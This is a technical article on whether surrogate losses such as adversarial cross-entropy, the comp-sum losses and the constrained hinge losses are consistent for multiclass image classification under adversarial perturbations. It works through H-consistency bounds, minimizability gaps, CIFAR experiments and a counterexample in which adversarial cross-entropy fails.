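# Consistency of multiclass adversarial losses: adversarial cross-entropy, comp-sum and constrained losses

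## Classifying many classes under attack, and what consistency means

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "ship". An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and adjusts it to label the altered pictures correctly.

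The developer wants a low error rate on attacked pictures. Because the error rate is very hard to optimise, the training algorithm lowers a substitute called a surrogate loss, normally the cross-entropy loss on attacked pictures. A surrogate is consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. Statisticians worked out much of the theory for the case without attacks in the 2000s. Most of the early results under attack concern two classes, and extending them to three or more takes new arguments.

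### Scores, attacks and errors

An unknown distribution generates pairs of an input x and a label y, which is one of K classes. A model h, such as a neural network with K outputs, assigns a score h(x,y) to every label and predicts the label with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels, so a positive margin means a correct prediction.

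The attacker may replace x by any x′ within distance γ, the attack radius. For images the most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The correct label stays y. The adversarial zero-one loss records whether the attacker can succeed:

ℓγ(h, x, y) = 1 if some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ receives a label other than y, and 0 otherwise.

The adversarial error, A(h), is the average of the adversarial zero-one loss over the distribution. If a model labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly and the attacker can flip 40 of those, the adversarial error is 0.45. A classifier with the lowest possible adversarial error is called an adversarial Bayes classifier, the standard term in work such as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025).

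Papers differ on how they treat ties for the highest score. *Multi-Class H-Consistency Bounds* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2022) counts a tie as an error under attack. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) picks the tied label with the highest index, which fits the definition above. Consider a model that gives every label the score 0 everywhere. Under the first convention, it errs on every picture. Under the second, it always predicts class K, even under attack, so it errs only on pictures from other classes. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) traces some of the contradictions between published results to small differences in definition, including this one.

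Adversarial error is hard to optimise directly. It averages zeros and ones, so a small change to the model's weights usually leaves it unchanged and gives no direction for improvement. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, state that the problem is NP-hard for most model classes, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in a reasonable time as it grows.

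Proofs exist for particular classes of classifiers. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies two-class classifiers that take the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Even when some classifier of this kind makes no errors under attack, it is computationally hard to find one whose error under the same attack is below a fixed constant smaller than 1/4, although the attack-free version of the task has an efficient algorithm. For linear classifiers, the paper gives an efficient algorithm under attack, again assuming that a perfectly robust one exists. Without that assumption, finding the most accurate linear classifier is NP-hard even with no attacker, as Johnson and Preparata proved in 1978. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) recounts this result.

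### Adversarial cross-entropy and how training lowers it

Cross-entropy first turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. Mao and colleagues place it in a wider family, the comp-sum losses, at parameter value τ = 1. Adversarial cross-entropy is the same loss at the worst input the attacker can reach:

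max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ of −log( exp h(x′,y) / Σⱼ exp h(x′,j) ).

Any loss can be treated in this way, and the result is a supremum-based loss. (Some authors, among them Fathony, Asif and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification*, use "adversarial surrogate loss" for an adversary who chooses the labels and leaves the inputs alone, which is a different subject.)

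Suppose a picture of class 1 has scores 2, 1 and 0. The softmax probability of class 1 is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the attacker can find a nearby picture with scores 1, 1.4 and 0, the probability falls to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05, and the prediction changes to class 2.

When the prediction at x′ is wrong, some other label scores at least as high as y, so y has probability at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. The adversarial error is therefore at most the average adversarial cross-entropy divided by log 2. This bound already shows that a model with adversarial cross-entropy close to zero is robust, so consistency theory matters when the loss cannot get near zero.

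That is the normal situation on anything but the easiest data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made adversarial training a standard method. Its best network on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 45.8% accuracy against the hardest direct attack in the paper. An error of 54.2% means that the average adversarial cross-entropy on those pictures is above 0.542 × 0.69, or about 0.37. Because the loss must be that large, the inequality does not show whether some other classifier would have done much better.

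Mądry and colleagues wrote training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation: choose the weights that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest cross-entropy the attacker can cause. One training step on CIFAR10 goes as follows. For each picture in a small batch, the algorithm starts from a random point within the allowed distance, which is 8 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values. It then computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has drifted more than 8 from its original value, the algorithm pulls it back to the limit. In symbols, with L for cross-entropy, α for the step size and Π for the pulling back,

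x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign ∇ₓL(x(t), y) ).

The attack, known as projected gradient descent, stops after seven such moves. The algorithm then treats the altered pictures as ordinary training data and takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on them.

The last step changes the weights, which also shifts the worst case. For continuously differentiable losses, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the exact worst input still gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Real networks violate these conditions because their activation functions have kinks and seven moves find only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of test pictures and found that the final loss values clustered tightly,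 with no outliers. They noted that this does not exclude an isolated, much worse input that gradient methods miss.

Adversarial training raises two separate questions. The first is whether the algorithm gets near the minimum of adversarial cross-entropy, and the evidence on this is experimental. The second is whether that minimum is the right target. Consistency theory addresses the second question and assumes the exact worst-case loss is available.

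### Consistency, calibration and bounds

The surrogate risk S(h) is the average supremum-based surrogate loss of a model h. H is the set of models under consideration, and A⋆(H) and S⋆(H) are the lowest adversarial error and surrogate risk attainable in H. The set of all measurable functions (in effect, every function anyone could write down) is called "all".

**Adversarial consistency.** Following Meunier and colleagues, a surrogate is consistent for a distribution if, for every sequence of models h₁, h₂, …,

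S(hₙ) → S⋆(all) implies A(hₙ) → A⋆(all),

and consistent without qualification if this holds for every distribution. The promise concerns a limit, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model. It gives no rate: a model whose surrogate risk is 0.01 above the minimum may still have an adversarial error far above the best. It also does not cover a fixed architecture, and that omission has consequences even without an attacker. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues cite a 2013 result of Long and Servedio in which, for some model classes and distributions, the error from minimising a consistent loss stays above a positive constant while the error from an inconsistent loss goes to zero. Replacing "all" by H on both sides gives H-consistency, which repairs the second defect and leaves the first.

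**Calibration.** Let p(x,y) be the probability of label y at input x. The conditional risk is the average loss at that one input, s(h,x) = Σ p(x,y) × loss(h,x,y), summed over y. If a picture has label 1 with probability 0.5, label 2 with 0.3 and label 3 with 0.2, a model that robustly predicts label 1 has conditional adversarial error 0.5, and no model does better there. Write a(h,x) for this conditional adversarial error, and a⋆(x) and s⋆(x) for the lowest values any model in H can reach at x. A surrogate is calibrated if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every model h in H,

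s(h,x) − s⋆(x) ≤ δ implies a(h,x) − a⋆(x) ≤ ε.

Calibration means that near-optimal surrogate values at a single input imply near-optimal error at that input. In the uniform version, the same δ works for all inputs and all label probabilities. The definition does not cover how models behave at several inputs at once.

**H-consistency bound.** This is an inequality that holds for every model in H:

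A(h) − A⋆(H) ≤ f( S(h) − S⋆(H) ),

where f is a non-decreasing function. It applies to a real model at a finite distance from the optimum, and together with a statistical estimate of that distance it yields a guarantee from a finite sample. Such a bound is worth having only if f(t) shrinks to zero with t. Negative results in this literature often take the form of a proof that f can never fall below some constant, such as 1/2.

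**Minimizability gap.** In most cases the bound that researchers can prove contains two further terms:

A(h) − A⋆(H) + Mₐ(H) ≤ Γ( S(h) − S⋆(H) + Mₛ(H) ),

where Γ is again a non-decreasing function and the gap is the best risk in H minus the average of the best conditional risks,

Mₛ(H) = S⋆(H) − average over x of s⋆(x),

with Mₐ(H) defined likewise from the adversarial error. The gap is never negative. The first term must use one model for all inputs, while the second may use a different model at each. Suppose H contains only models that ignore the input, and the data consist of two equally common pictures, one of class 1 and one of class 2. Every model in H errs at least half the time, yet for each picture taken alone some model in H gets it right, so the gap for the error is 1/2.

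A positive surrogate gap weakens the guarantee. With Γ(t) = t, Mₛ = 0.20 and Mₐ = 0.05, a model that attains the best surrogate risk in H could still have an adversarial error 0.15 above the best. More training does not reduce the gap, which depends only on the distribution, the loss and H. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues say one cannot hope to estimate or minimise it.

### One input at a time

Without an attacker the whole subject comes down to small problems, one per input. The loss at x depends only on the K numbers h(x,1), …, h(x,K). If every measurable function is available, the choice of those numbers at one input places no constraint on the choice at any other. The best overall risk is then the average of the best conditional risks, the minimizability gap is zero, and the excess risk splits up:

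S(h) − S⋆(all) = average over x of [ s(h,x) − s⋆(x) ].

Every term in that average is non-negative, and this is what lets calibration do its work. Take a uniformly calibrated loss, fix ε, and take the matching δ. Suppose the excess surrogate risk is e. By Markov's inequality, the inputs whose own excess is larger than δ have total probability at most e/δ, and at those inputs the excess error is at most 1. Everywhere else calibration holds the excess error to ε. Adding the two parts,

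excess error ≤ ε + e/δ.

As training drives e to zero, the second term vanishes, and since ε was arbitrary, the excess error goes to zero too. Calibration at single inputs therefore implies consistency. For two classes and continuous margin-based losses, the two properties are equivalent, a theorem that Meunier and colleagues credit to Zhang, to Bartlett and co-authors, and to Steinwart.

With an attacker, the loss at x depends on the scores throughout the ball of radius γ around x. For one input considered alone, this does not raise the best conditional risk, since a model can use the same scores across the whole ball. Meunier and colleagues prove this for two classes. With two inputs at distance 1.5γ, the midpoint is 0.75γ from each, so the attacker can reach it from both. If the best label is class 1 for one input and class 2 for the other, the model can give the midpoint only one label,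 so the attacker can force a wrong prediction for at least one of them. The best scores for each input then cannot be combined into one model, and the minimizability gap can be positive even over all measurable functions.

The excess risk then obeys a different identity:

S(h) − S⋆(all) = average over x of [ s(h,x) − s⋆(x) ] − Mₛ(all).

When training brings the left side to zero, the average excess at single inputs converges to Mₛ(all). If Mₛ(all) is positive, a substantial fraction of inputs may remain well above their own optimum, where calibration gives no information about the error, so the Markov argument fails at its first step. Another argument might still establish consistency for a given loss or distribution.

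Bao, Scott and Sugiyama inferred in 2020 that certain calibrated losses for linear two-class models were also consistent under attack. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues showed a year later that this inference is invalid by giving calibrated losses that are not consistent, and their simulations on artificial data supported this. Calibration is still necessary, because a distribution can be concentrated on a single input, and consistency for that distribution amounts to calibration at that input. Zhong's *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) still describes calibration as necessary but not sufficient for consistency within a model class under attack.

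## Cross-entropy and the other multiclass losses without an attacker

Without an attacker, cross-entropy is consistent for any number of classes, a result that Mao and colleagues credit to Zhang (2004). Some older losses that are consistent for two classes are not consistent for three.

### Four families of losses

With two classes, a loss depends on a single number, the difference between the two scores. With K classes, the correct label has K − 1 such differences, and there are several ways to combine them. Most use a nonnegative, nonincreasing auxiliary function Φ. The usual choices are the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t), its square, the exponential e^(−t), and the clipped margin loss, which is 1 for t up to 0 and falls linearly to 0 at t = ρ. All are convex except the clipped margin loss.

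Crammer and Singer's max loss (2001) applies Φ to the margin and ignores every label except the correct one and its closest rival:

Φ( h(x,y) − max over y′≠y of h(x,y′) ).

Weston and Watkins (1998) add up Φ over all the wrong labels, which gives the sum loss:

Σ over y′≠y of Φ( h(x,y) − h(x,y′) ).

Lee, Lin and Wahba (2004) apply Φ only to the scores of the wrong labels and require the K scores to add up to zero. This is the constrained loss:

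Σ over y′≠y of Φ( −h(x,y′) ), with Σ over all y of h(x,y) = 0.

A comp-sum loss passes a sum of exponentials through a second function, Φ^τ:

The comp-sum loss of a scoring function h on an example (x, y) is Φ^τ( Σ over y′≠y of exp( h(x,y′) − h(x,y) ) ), where Φ^τ(u) = ((1+u)^(1−τ) − 1)/(1−τ) for τ ≠ 1, and Φ^τ(u) = log(1+u) for τ = 1.

Each family also has a supremum-based version for attacked inputs.

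Suppose an input has scores 2, 1 and 0. The constrained loss requires scores that sum to zero, so it uses 1, 0 and −1. The losses for each possible correct label are as follows.

| Loss | Class 1 correct | Class 2 correct | Class 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max, hinge | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum, hinge | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Constrained, hinge | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Comp-sum, τ = 1 (cross-entropy) | 0.41 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

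The comp-sum formula is easier to read in terms of s, the softmax probability of the correct label. Since 1 + u = 1/s, the loss is (1 − s^(τ−1))/(τ − 1), or −log s at τ = 1.

| τ | Name | Loss | At s = 0.67 | At s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sum-exponential | 1/s − 1 | 0.50 | 99 |
| 1 | cross-entropy | −log s | 0.41 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | generalized cross-entropy (any τ between 1 and 2) | 2(1 − √s) | 0.37 | 1.8 |
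| 2 | mean absolute error | 1 − s | 0.33 | 0.99 |

The value of τ matters most for examples the model gets badly wrong. One mislabelled image can dominate the sum-exponential loss, but its mean absolute error is at most 1.

### Where the hinge loss fails

If an input belongs to class 1 half the time, to class 2 half the time, and never to class 3, predicting class 1 or class 2 gives an error of 1/2, and predicting class 3 gives an error of 1. For a max loss with any convex Φ, the margin m₁ of class 1 is at most h₁ − h₂ and the margin m₂ of class 2 is at most h₂ − h₁, so m₁ + m₂ ≤ 0. By convexity, the conditional risk ½Φ(m₁) + ½Φ(m₂) is at least Φ(0), and three equal scores reach that minimum. Raising the score of class 3 by a small ε then changes both margins to −ε and the conditional risk to Φ(−ε), which is arbitrarily close to the minimum for small enough ε. The model now predicts class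 3, with an excess error of 1/2.

Awasthi and colleagues prove more generally that, for more than two classes and convex Φ, any function f that bounds the excess error in terms of the excess max-loss risk is at least 1/2 everywhere. This holds for every symmetric set of models, meaning one in which every class can use the same family of score functions. Convex Φ do have useful bounds with two classes, where there is no third label to predict.

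The hinge version goes wrong only at inputs where no label has a probability above 1/2. If the top-scoring label has probability p and margin m between 0 and 1, the conditional risk is at least 1 + m(1 − 2p). When p exceeds 1/2, a larger margin lowers this value, and the minimum is at the correct prediction with margin 1. When every label's probability is below 1/2, any positive margin raises the risk, so the risk is lowest when all scores are equal. Awasthi and colleagues also show that, on data that some model in H labels perfectly, the excess error is at most the excess max-loss risk plus its minimizability gap. This holds if Φ falls to zero and H is also complete, meaning that every score can take any real value at every input.

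The sum loss with the hinge fails more narrowly. With label probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the scores (2, 1, 0) put the classes in the right order and have a conditional risk of 1.5, which is the minimum. The scores (1, 1, 0) have the same risk. Raising the second score to 1 + ε adds only ε/3 to the risk, but the model then predicts class 2, with an excess error of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Awasthi and colleagues prove that no bound for this loss can fall below the same constant, 1/6.

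The constrained loss with the hinge avoids both problems. Grouping its conditional risk by score instead of by label gives

Σ over y of (1 − p(x,y)) × max(0, 1 + h(x,y)),

so the loss charges each label's score in proportion to the probability that the label is wrong. Because the scores sum to zero, the terms max(0, 1 + h(x,y)) add up to at least K. The cheapest arrangement puts all of this on the most likely label, at a cost of K(1 − p_max), where p_max is the highest label probability. If the model predicts some other label j, its excess conditional risk is at least (p_max − p(x,j)) × (1 + h(x,j)). The top score of a set that sums to zero cannot be negative, so the excess risk is at least p_max − p(x,j), which is exactly the excess error at x. Averaging over inputs gives a bound with constant 1.

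The table gives the upper bounds on excess error that Awasthi and colleagues prove for K > 2 when H is symmetric and complete and the minimizability gaps are zero. Here t is the excess surrogate risk.

| Family | Hinge | Squared hinge | Exponential | Clipped margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | no useful bound | no useful bound | no useful bound | t |
| Sum | no useful bound | √t | √(2t) | t |
| Constrained | t | √t | √(2t) | t |

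When H contains all measurable functions, the gaps are zero, so every bound in the table also implies consistency. The clipped margin loss has the best entries in the table, but it is constant wherever the margin is negative, so misclassified examples give gradient descent no direction for improvement.

### The bound for comp-sum losses

Mao and colleagues proved the first H-consistency bounds for cross-entropy, as part of a theorem that covers every τ ≥ 0. If H is symmetric and complete, then for every model in H and every distribution,

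excess error + its gap ≤ Γ_τ( excess surrogate risk + its gap ).

Linear models and networks with one hidden layer satisfy both conditions if their bias terms are unlimited.

The proof compares the model with a slightly altered one at a single input. For cross-entropy it goes as follows.

1. Suppose the most likely label has probability p and the model predicts another label, with probability q. The excess error at this input is β = p − q. Let b be the softmax probability that the model gives the most likely label and a the one it gives its prediction, so a ≥ b.
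2. Move score between these two labels while keeping the sum of their exponentials, and every other score, fixed. The losses for all the other labels stay the same and cancel in the comparison. Completeness and symmetry guarantee that H contains a model with the new scores.
3. The best way to split a + b is in the ratio p to q. The resulting fall in conditional risk is smallest when a = b, where it equals p log(2p/(p+q)) + q log(2q/(p+q)).
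4. For a given β, this quantity is smallest when p + q = 1. It then equals ½(1+β) log(1+β) + ½(1−β) log(1−β), which is at least β²/2.
5. The function of β in the last step is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the relation also holds between the averages over all inputs.

For an input with label probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a model that predicts class 2 has an excess error of 0.2. Step 3 shows that its excess cross-entropy at that input is at least 0.5 log 1.25 + 0.3 log 0.75, or about 0.025.

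When the gaps are zero, the excess error under cross-entropy is at most √(2t). Other values of τ change step 3, and Mao and colleagues simplify the resulting bounds to √(2^τ (2−τ) t) for τ below 1, √(2K^(τ−1) t) for τ from 1 up to 2, and (τ−1)K^(τ−1) t for τ of 2 or more. The next table gives the resulting limits on the excess error.

| τ | Limit | K = 10, t = 0.02 | K = 10, t = 0.0002 | K = 100, t = 0.02 | K = 100, t = 0.0002 |
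|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √(2t) | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 1 | √(2t) | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 1.5 | √(2√K t) | 0.36 | 0.036 | 0.63 | 0.063 |
| 2 | K t | 0.20 | 0.002 | 2.0 (no information) | 0.020 |

The square root appears because, under cross-entropy, confusing two labels whose probabilities differ by β may add as little as β²/2 to the excess risk. Halving the limit on the error therefore requires cutting the excess risk to a quarter. Under mean absolute error the same mistake adds an amount proportional to β, so the limit shrinks as fast as the risk does. This limit is lower than the cross-entropy limit only when the excess risk t is below 2/K², which is 0.02 for ten classes and 0.0002 for a hundred. The rows are also not strictly comparable, since the losses have different scales and an excess of 0.02 may be much harder to reach for one than for another.

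The dependence on K comes from how the loss behaves at small probabilities. If the predicted label and the most likely label both have softmax probability s, the saving in step 3 is s^(τ−1) times a quantity that does not involve s. At τ = 1 this factor is 1, so K has no effect. For τ above 1 the saving is smallest when s is smallest, and s, as the largest softmax probability, can be as low as 1/K.

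Mao and colleagues show that the exact bound Γ_τ cannot be improved for τ between 0 and 1. Their worst case for ten classes has one input with label probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 on two classes, equal scores for those two, and very low scores for the other eight. The excess cross-entropy is 0.0201, and the excess error is 0.2 if the tie goes to the less likely class, so the table's figure of 0.20 is close to exact.

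Mao, Mohri and Zhong, in *H-Consistency Bounds*, later derived the same bounds from one general formula and stated that it is tight at every level of excess error. A direct calculation contradicts this for mean absolute error with more than two classes. An excess error of 1 requires an input whose label is certain and a model that predicts a different label. The correct label then has softmax probability at most 1/2, so the excess surrogate risk is at least 1/2, whereas the formula allows it to be as low as 1/K. The factor K is still exact for small excess errors. With ten classes, suppose nine labels have probability 0.11 and the tenth has 0.01, and the model gives all ten nearly equal scores with the tenth slightly ahead. The excess error is then 0.10 and the excess surrogate risk is about 0.01. The same construction works up to an excess error of 1/(K − 1), or 0.11 for ten classes, so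 no model reaches the 0.20 limit in the bottom row.

### Minimizability gaps and accuracy on CIFAR

The table assumed zero gaps, and a real model class usually has positive ones. Mao and colleagues compare the gaps across τ for data in which each input has only one possible label and for models whose scores fill the range from −Λ to Λ. The gap is then at most

Φ^τ(R₀) − Φ^τ( (K−1) e^(−2Λ) ),

where R₀ is the lowest sum-exponential risk in H. The second term is the loss at an input where the correct label has score Λ and all the others have −Λ. This limit never increases as τ grows. With ten classes, Λ = 2 and R₀ = 0.2, it is 0.035 for τ = 0, 0.030 for τ = 1, 0.027 for τ = 1.5 and 0.025 for τ = 2.

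Putting these values into the rates gives an upper bound on the error of a model that has already reached the lowest surrogate risk in H. The bounds are 0.27, 0.24, 0.42 and 0.25, in the same order, and cross-entropy's is the lowest by a small margin. They are only a rough guide, because the theorem behind the rates requires unbounded scores while the gap formula assumes bounded ones, and the formula gives only an upper bound on the gap.

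Mao and colleagues also trained ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, without an attacker on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes. They trained for 200 epochs, chose the best of three initial learning rates for each loss, and reported the mean accuracy over three runs.

| τ | CIFAR10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.37 | 57.87 |
| 0.5 | 90.28 | 65.52 |
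| 1 | 92.59 | 70.93 |
| 1.5 | 92.03 | 69.87 |
| 2 | 90.35 | 8.99 |

Cross-entropy performs best on both datasets. Mao and colleagues attribute the decline below τ = 1 to the larger gaps and the decline above it to the factor that grows with K. They add that mean absolute error is hard to optimise, which probably explains most of the collapse on CIFAR-100. The derivative of a comp-sum loss with respect to the correct score is −s^(τ−1)(1 − s). A network that starts with equal probabilities on a hundred classes has s = 0.01, so the derivative has size 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.0099 under mean absolute error. The bounds assume a low surrogate risk, but the experiment tests optimisation and consistency together, so it is weak evidence for the bounds.

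### Bounded models, smooth losses and clear labels

Completeness is a strong assumption, since real models have limited weights. It also causes a problem for the finite-sample version of the bound, which needs an upper limit on the loss, but cross-entropy has none if scores can take any value. *H-Consistency Bounds* replaces completeness with the condition that each score can take every value between −Λ(x) and Λ(x). For linear models with weights of norm at most W and biases of at most B, Λ(x) is W‖x‖ + B. The same paper criticises a 2023 bound by Zheng and co-authors for cross-entropy with linear models. Under that bound's assumption about the data, it reduces to a comparison with the best of all measurable functions, so it gives no information specific to linear models.

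Zhong shows in his 2025 thesis that all smooth comp-sum and smooth constrained losses have a square-root rate near zero. Switching between these losses therefore does not improve the rate, and the choice among them depends on the number of classes and the size of the gaps.

Faster rates need either a loss with a kink, such as the constrained hinge, or more information about the model or the data. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) lets the constants vary with the model and the input. For constrained losses, its bounds include a factor that depends on the model. Such a factor can arise in the earlier proof for the constrained hinge, where the last step replaced 1 + h(x,j) with 1. Keeping 1 + h(x,j) makes the bound on the excess error four times smaller for a model whose top score is always at least 3.

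They also derive better bounds under Tsybakov's noise condition, which limits how often the most likely labels are nearly tied. As an extreme case for cross-entropy, suppose the most likely label leads every other label by at least δ at every input. Any mistake then has β ≥ δ, so β ≤ β²/δ. By step 4, this is at most 2/δ times the excess risk at that input. The excess error is therefore at most 2t/δ, which is linear in t and does not depend on K. With δ = 0.5 and t = 0.02, the bound falls from 0.20 to 0.08.

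## A distribution on which adversarial cross-entropy fails

Cross-entropy is consistent for any number of classes when the inputs are unaltered, but not when an attacker can alter them. On one simple distribution, a sequence of models brings the adversarial cross-entropy arbitrarily close to its minimum, yet the attacker succeeds on every input.

### Two classes on the same ball

Meunier and colleagues devised the two-class form of the example, in which all the data sit at a single input labelled class 1 or class 2 with equal probability. The models in their proof have scores close to zero, with one sign at that input and the opposite sign everywhere else, so the attacker can always cause a wrong prediction. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, spread both classes uniformly over a ball and let the attacker move an input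 by up to twice the ball's radius. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, the ball's radius equals the attack radius, which is enough because the attacker can still move every input to the centre.

Adding K − 2 classes that never occur turns this into a counterexample for multiclass cross-entropy. Classes 1 and 2 each have probability 1/2, and the inputs of both are uniform on the ball of radius γ around the origin. At every input the label is therefore a coin flip between class 1 and class 2. For each n, let the model hₙ have these scores:

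| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Every other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin | 1/n | 0 | −n |
| Any other point | 0 | 1/n | −n |

The model predicts class 1 at the origin and class 2 everywhere else. The top score is never tied, so the convention for ties doesn't matter. The proof has four steps.

1. The lowest possible adversarial error is 1/2. A model that always predicts class 1 is wrong exactly when the label is 2, whatever the attacker does. No model can beat 1/2, since the label is a coin flip even if the attacker does nothing.
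2. The adversarial error of hₙ is 1. If the label is 2, the attacker moves the input to the origin, where the model predicts class 1. If the label is 1, any point other than the origin will do. Every input in the ball has both kinds of point within reach.
3. The lowest adversarial cross-entropy is log 2. The attacker can leave the input alone, so the worst-case loss is at least the ordinary loss. Write s₁ and s₂ for the softmax probabilities of the two classes. The ordinary conditional risk is −½ log(s₁s₂). Because s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1, the product is at most 1/4 and the risk is at least log 2. A model with scores 0, 0 and −n at every input comes as close to log 2 as desired when n grows.
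4. The adversarial cross-entropy of hₙ tends to log 2. Whichever label is correct, the attacker's best point gives that label the score 0 and its rival the score 1/n. The loss at every input is therefore

log( 1 + e^(1/n) + (K − 2)e^(−n) ),

which tends to log 2 as n grows.

With ten classes the numbers are as follows.

| n | Adversarial cross-entropy | Excess over log 2 | Adversarial error | Lowest possible error |
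|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.896 | 1.203 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.051 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.698 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1000 | 0.694 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.5 |

The surrogate risk converges to its minimum while the adversarial error does not change, so adversarial cross-entropy is not consistent for two or more classes. There is also no useful bound, because any function f that bounds the excess adversarial error in terms of the excess adversarial cross-entropy, for all models and distributions, must be at least 1/2 at every positive value.

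Linear models fail in the same way as the models hₙ, which look contrived because a single point decides everything. Let x₁ be the first coordinate of the input, and give class 1 the score x₁/(nγ), class 2 the score 0 and the others −n. The boundary between classes 1 and 2 cuts the ball in half. An input strictly inside the ball has |x₁| < γ, so the attacker can push it to either side of the boundary, and the adversarial error is again 1. The attacker can reach only points with |x₁| ≤ 2γ, where the scores of classes 1 and 2 differ by at most 2/n, so the loss again tends to log 2. Any set of models that contains linear functions with freely chosen weights and biases therefore has the same problem.

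### Why tied scores cause the failure

At even odds, cross-entropy is lowest when classes 1 and 2 have equal scores. Near this tie, a tiny change in the scores can reverse the prediction while barely changing the loss. This is harmless without an attacker. The ordinary error of hₙ is 1/2, the best possible, because either prediction is wrong half the time. With an attacker, predictions at neighbouring points must agree to avoid additional error, and cross-entropy does not favour agreement because its minimum is at the tie.

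Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) gave much the same intuition for linear models in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. When both labels are about equally likely, convex losses are lowest close to the decision boundary, where attacks succeed most easily.

An input is mixed if the attacker can reach a point where the prediction is not class 1 and also a point where it is not class 2. At a mixed input, the attacker can bring the correct label's softmax probability down to 1/2 or less, whichever of the two labels is correct, so the worst-case cross-entropy is at least log 2. Without mixing, the lowest possible expected cross-entropy is the entropy of the label, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the probability of class 1. For p = 0.6 the entropy is 0.673, so mixing adds at least 0.020 to the loss. For p = 0.51 it adds at least 0.0002.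 At p = 0.5 the entropy is exactly log 2, and the minimum increase is zero.

The minimizability gap is zero here, because the lowest conditional risk is log 2 at every input of the ball and the lowest overall risk is also log 2. The failure comes from a lack of calibration rather than from a positive gap, which is why Meunier and colleagues needed only one input.

The failure does not appear at the exact minimum. With two classes, the model whose scores are tied everywhere minimises the adversarial cross-entropy, and if ties always go to the same label, it also has the lowest adversarial error. Frank and Niles-Weed show that without an attacker, a loss is consistent exactly when every minimiser of the surrogate risk, with infinite scores allowed, also minimises the error. One can then study minimisers instead of sequences of models that approach the minimum. Under attack this equivalence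 fails, so one must also study models near the minimum, which are all that training produces.

If a tie counts as an error for both labels, convex losses fail for a simpler reason. Meunier and colleagues put all the data at one input, with both labels equally likely, and consider the model that scores zero everywhere. That model minimises any convex loss, but under this convention its error is 1 even without an attacker, while the optimum is 1/2. They conclude that the convention is unsuitable for studying consistency. The failure of hₙ does not depend on how ties are counted.

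### The two-class criterion

With two classes, a margin-based loss is a function φ(α), where α is the score of the correct label minus the score of the other. Frank and Niles-Weed assume that φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and that it tends to zero as α grows. Their models are all measurable functions, and the attacker moves inputs within a ball of fixed radius in some norm. Under these assumptions, the loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

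min over α of [ ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ] < φ(0),

where the minimum may be a limit that no finite α attains. The left side is the lowest conditional risk at even odds, and the right side is the loss at a tie.

The same-ball example proves that the condition is necessary. If the two sides are equal, a sequence of nearly tied models reaches the minimum surrogate risk even though the attacker succeeds everywhere.

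To prove the other direction, suppose the criterion holds. A mixed input has conditional risk at least φ(0), whatever the label probabilities, because the attacker can bring α to zero or below for both labels. The lowest conditional risk is never larger than its value at even odds. So the conditional risk of every mixed input exceeds the lowest possible by at least a fixed positive amount. That is enough for calibration, but under attack calibration does not guarantee consistency.

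Frank and Niles-Weed get around this with a minimax theorem. Under this theorem, the lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on a hardest version of the data, which an attacker prepares in advance by moving each input by at most γ. If the adversarial surrogate risk of a sequence of models tends to its minimum, their ordinary surrogate risk on the moved data must also tend to its minimum. The criterion implies that, for some c, scores between −c and c are worse than optimal by a fixed amount whatever the class odds, so the share of moved inputs with such scores tends to zero.

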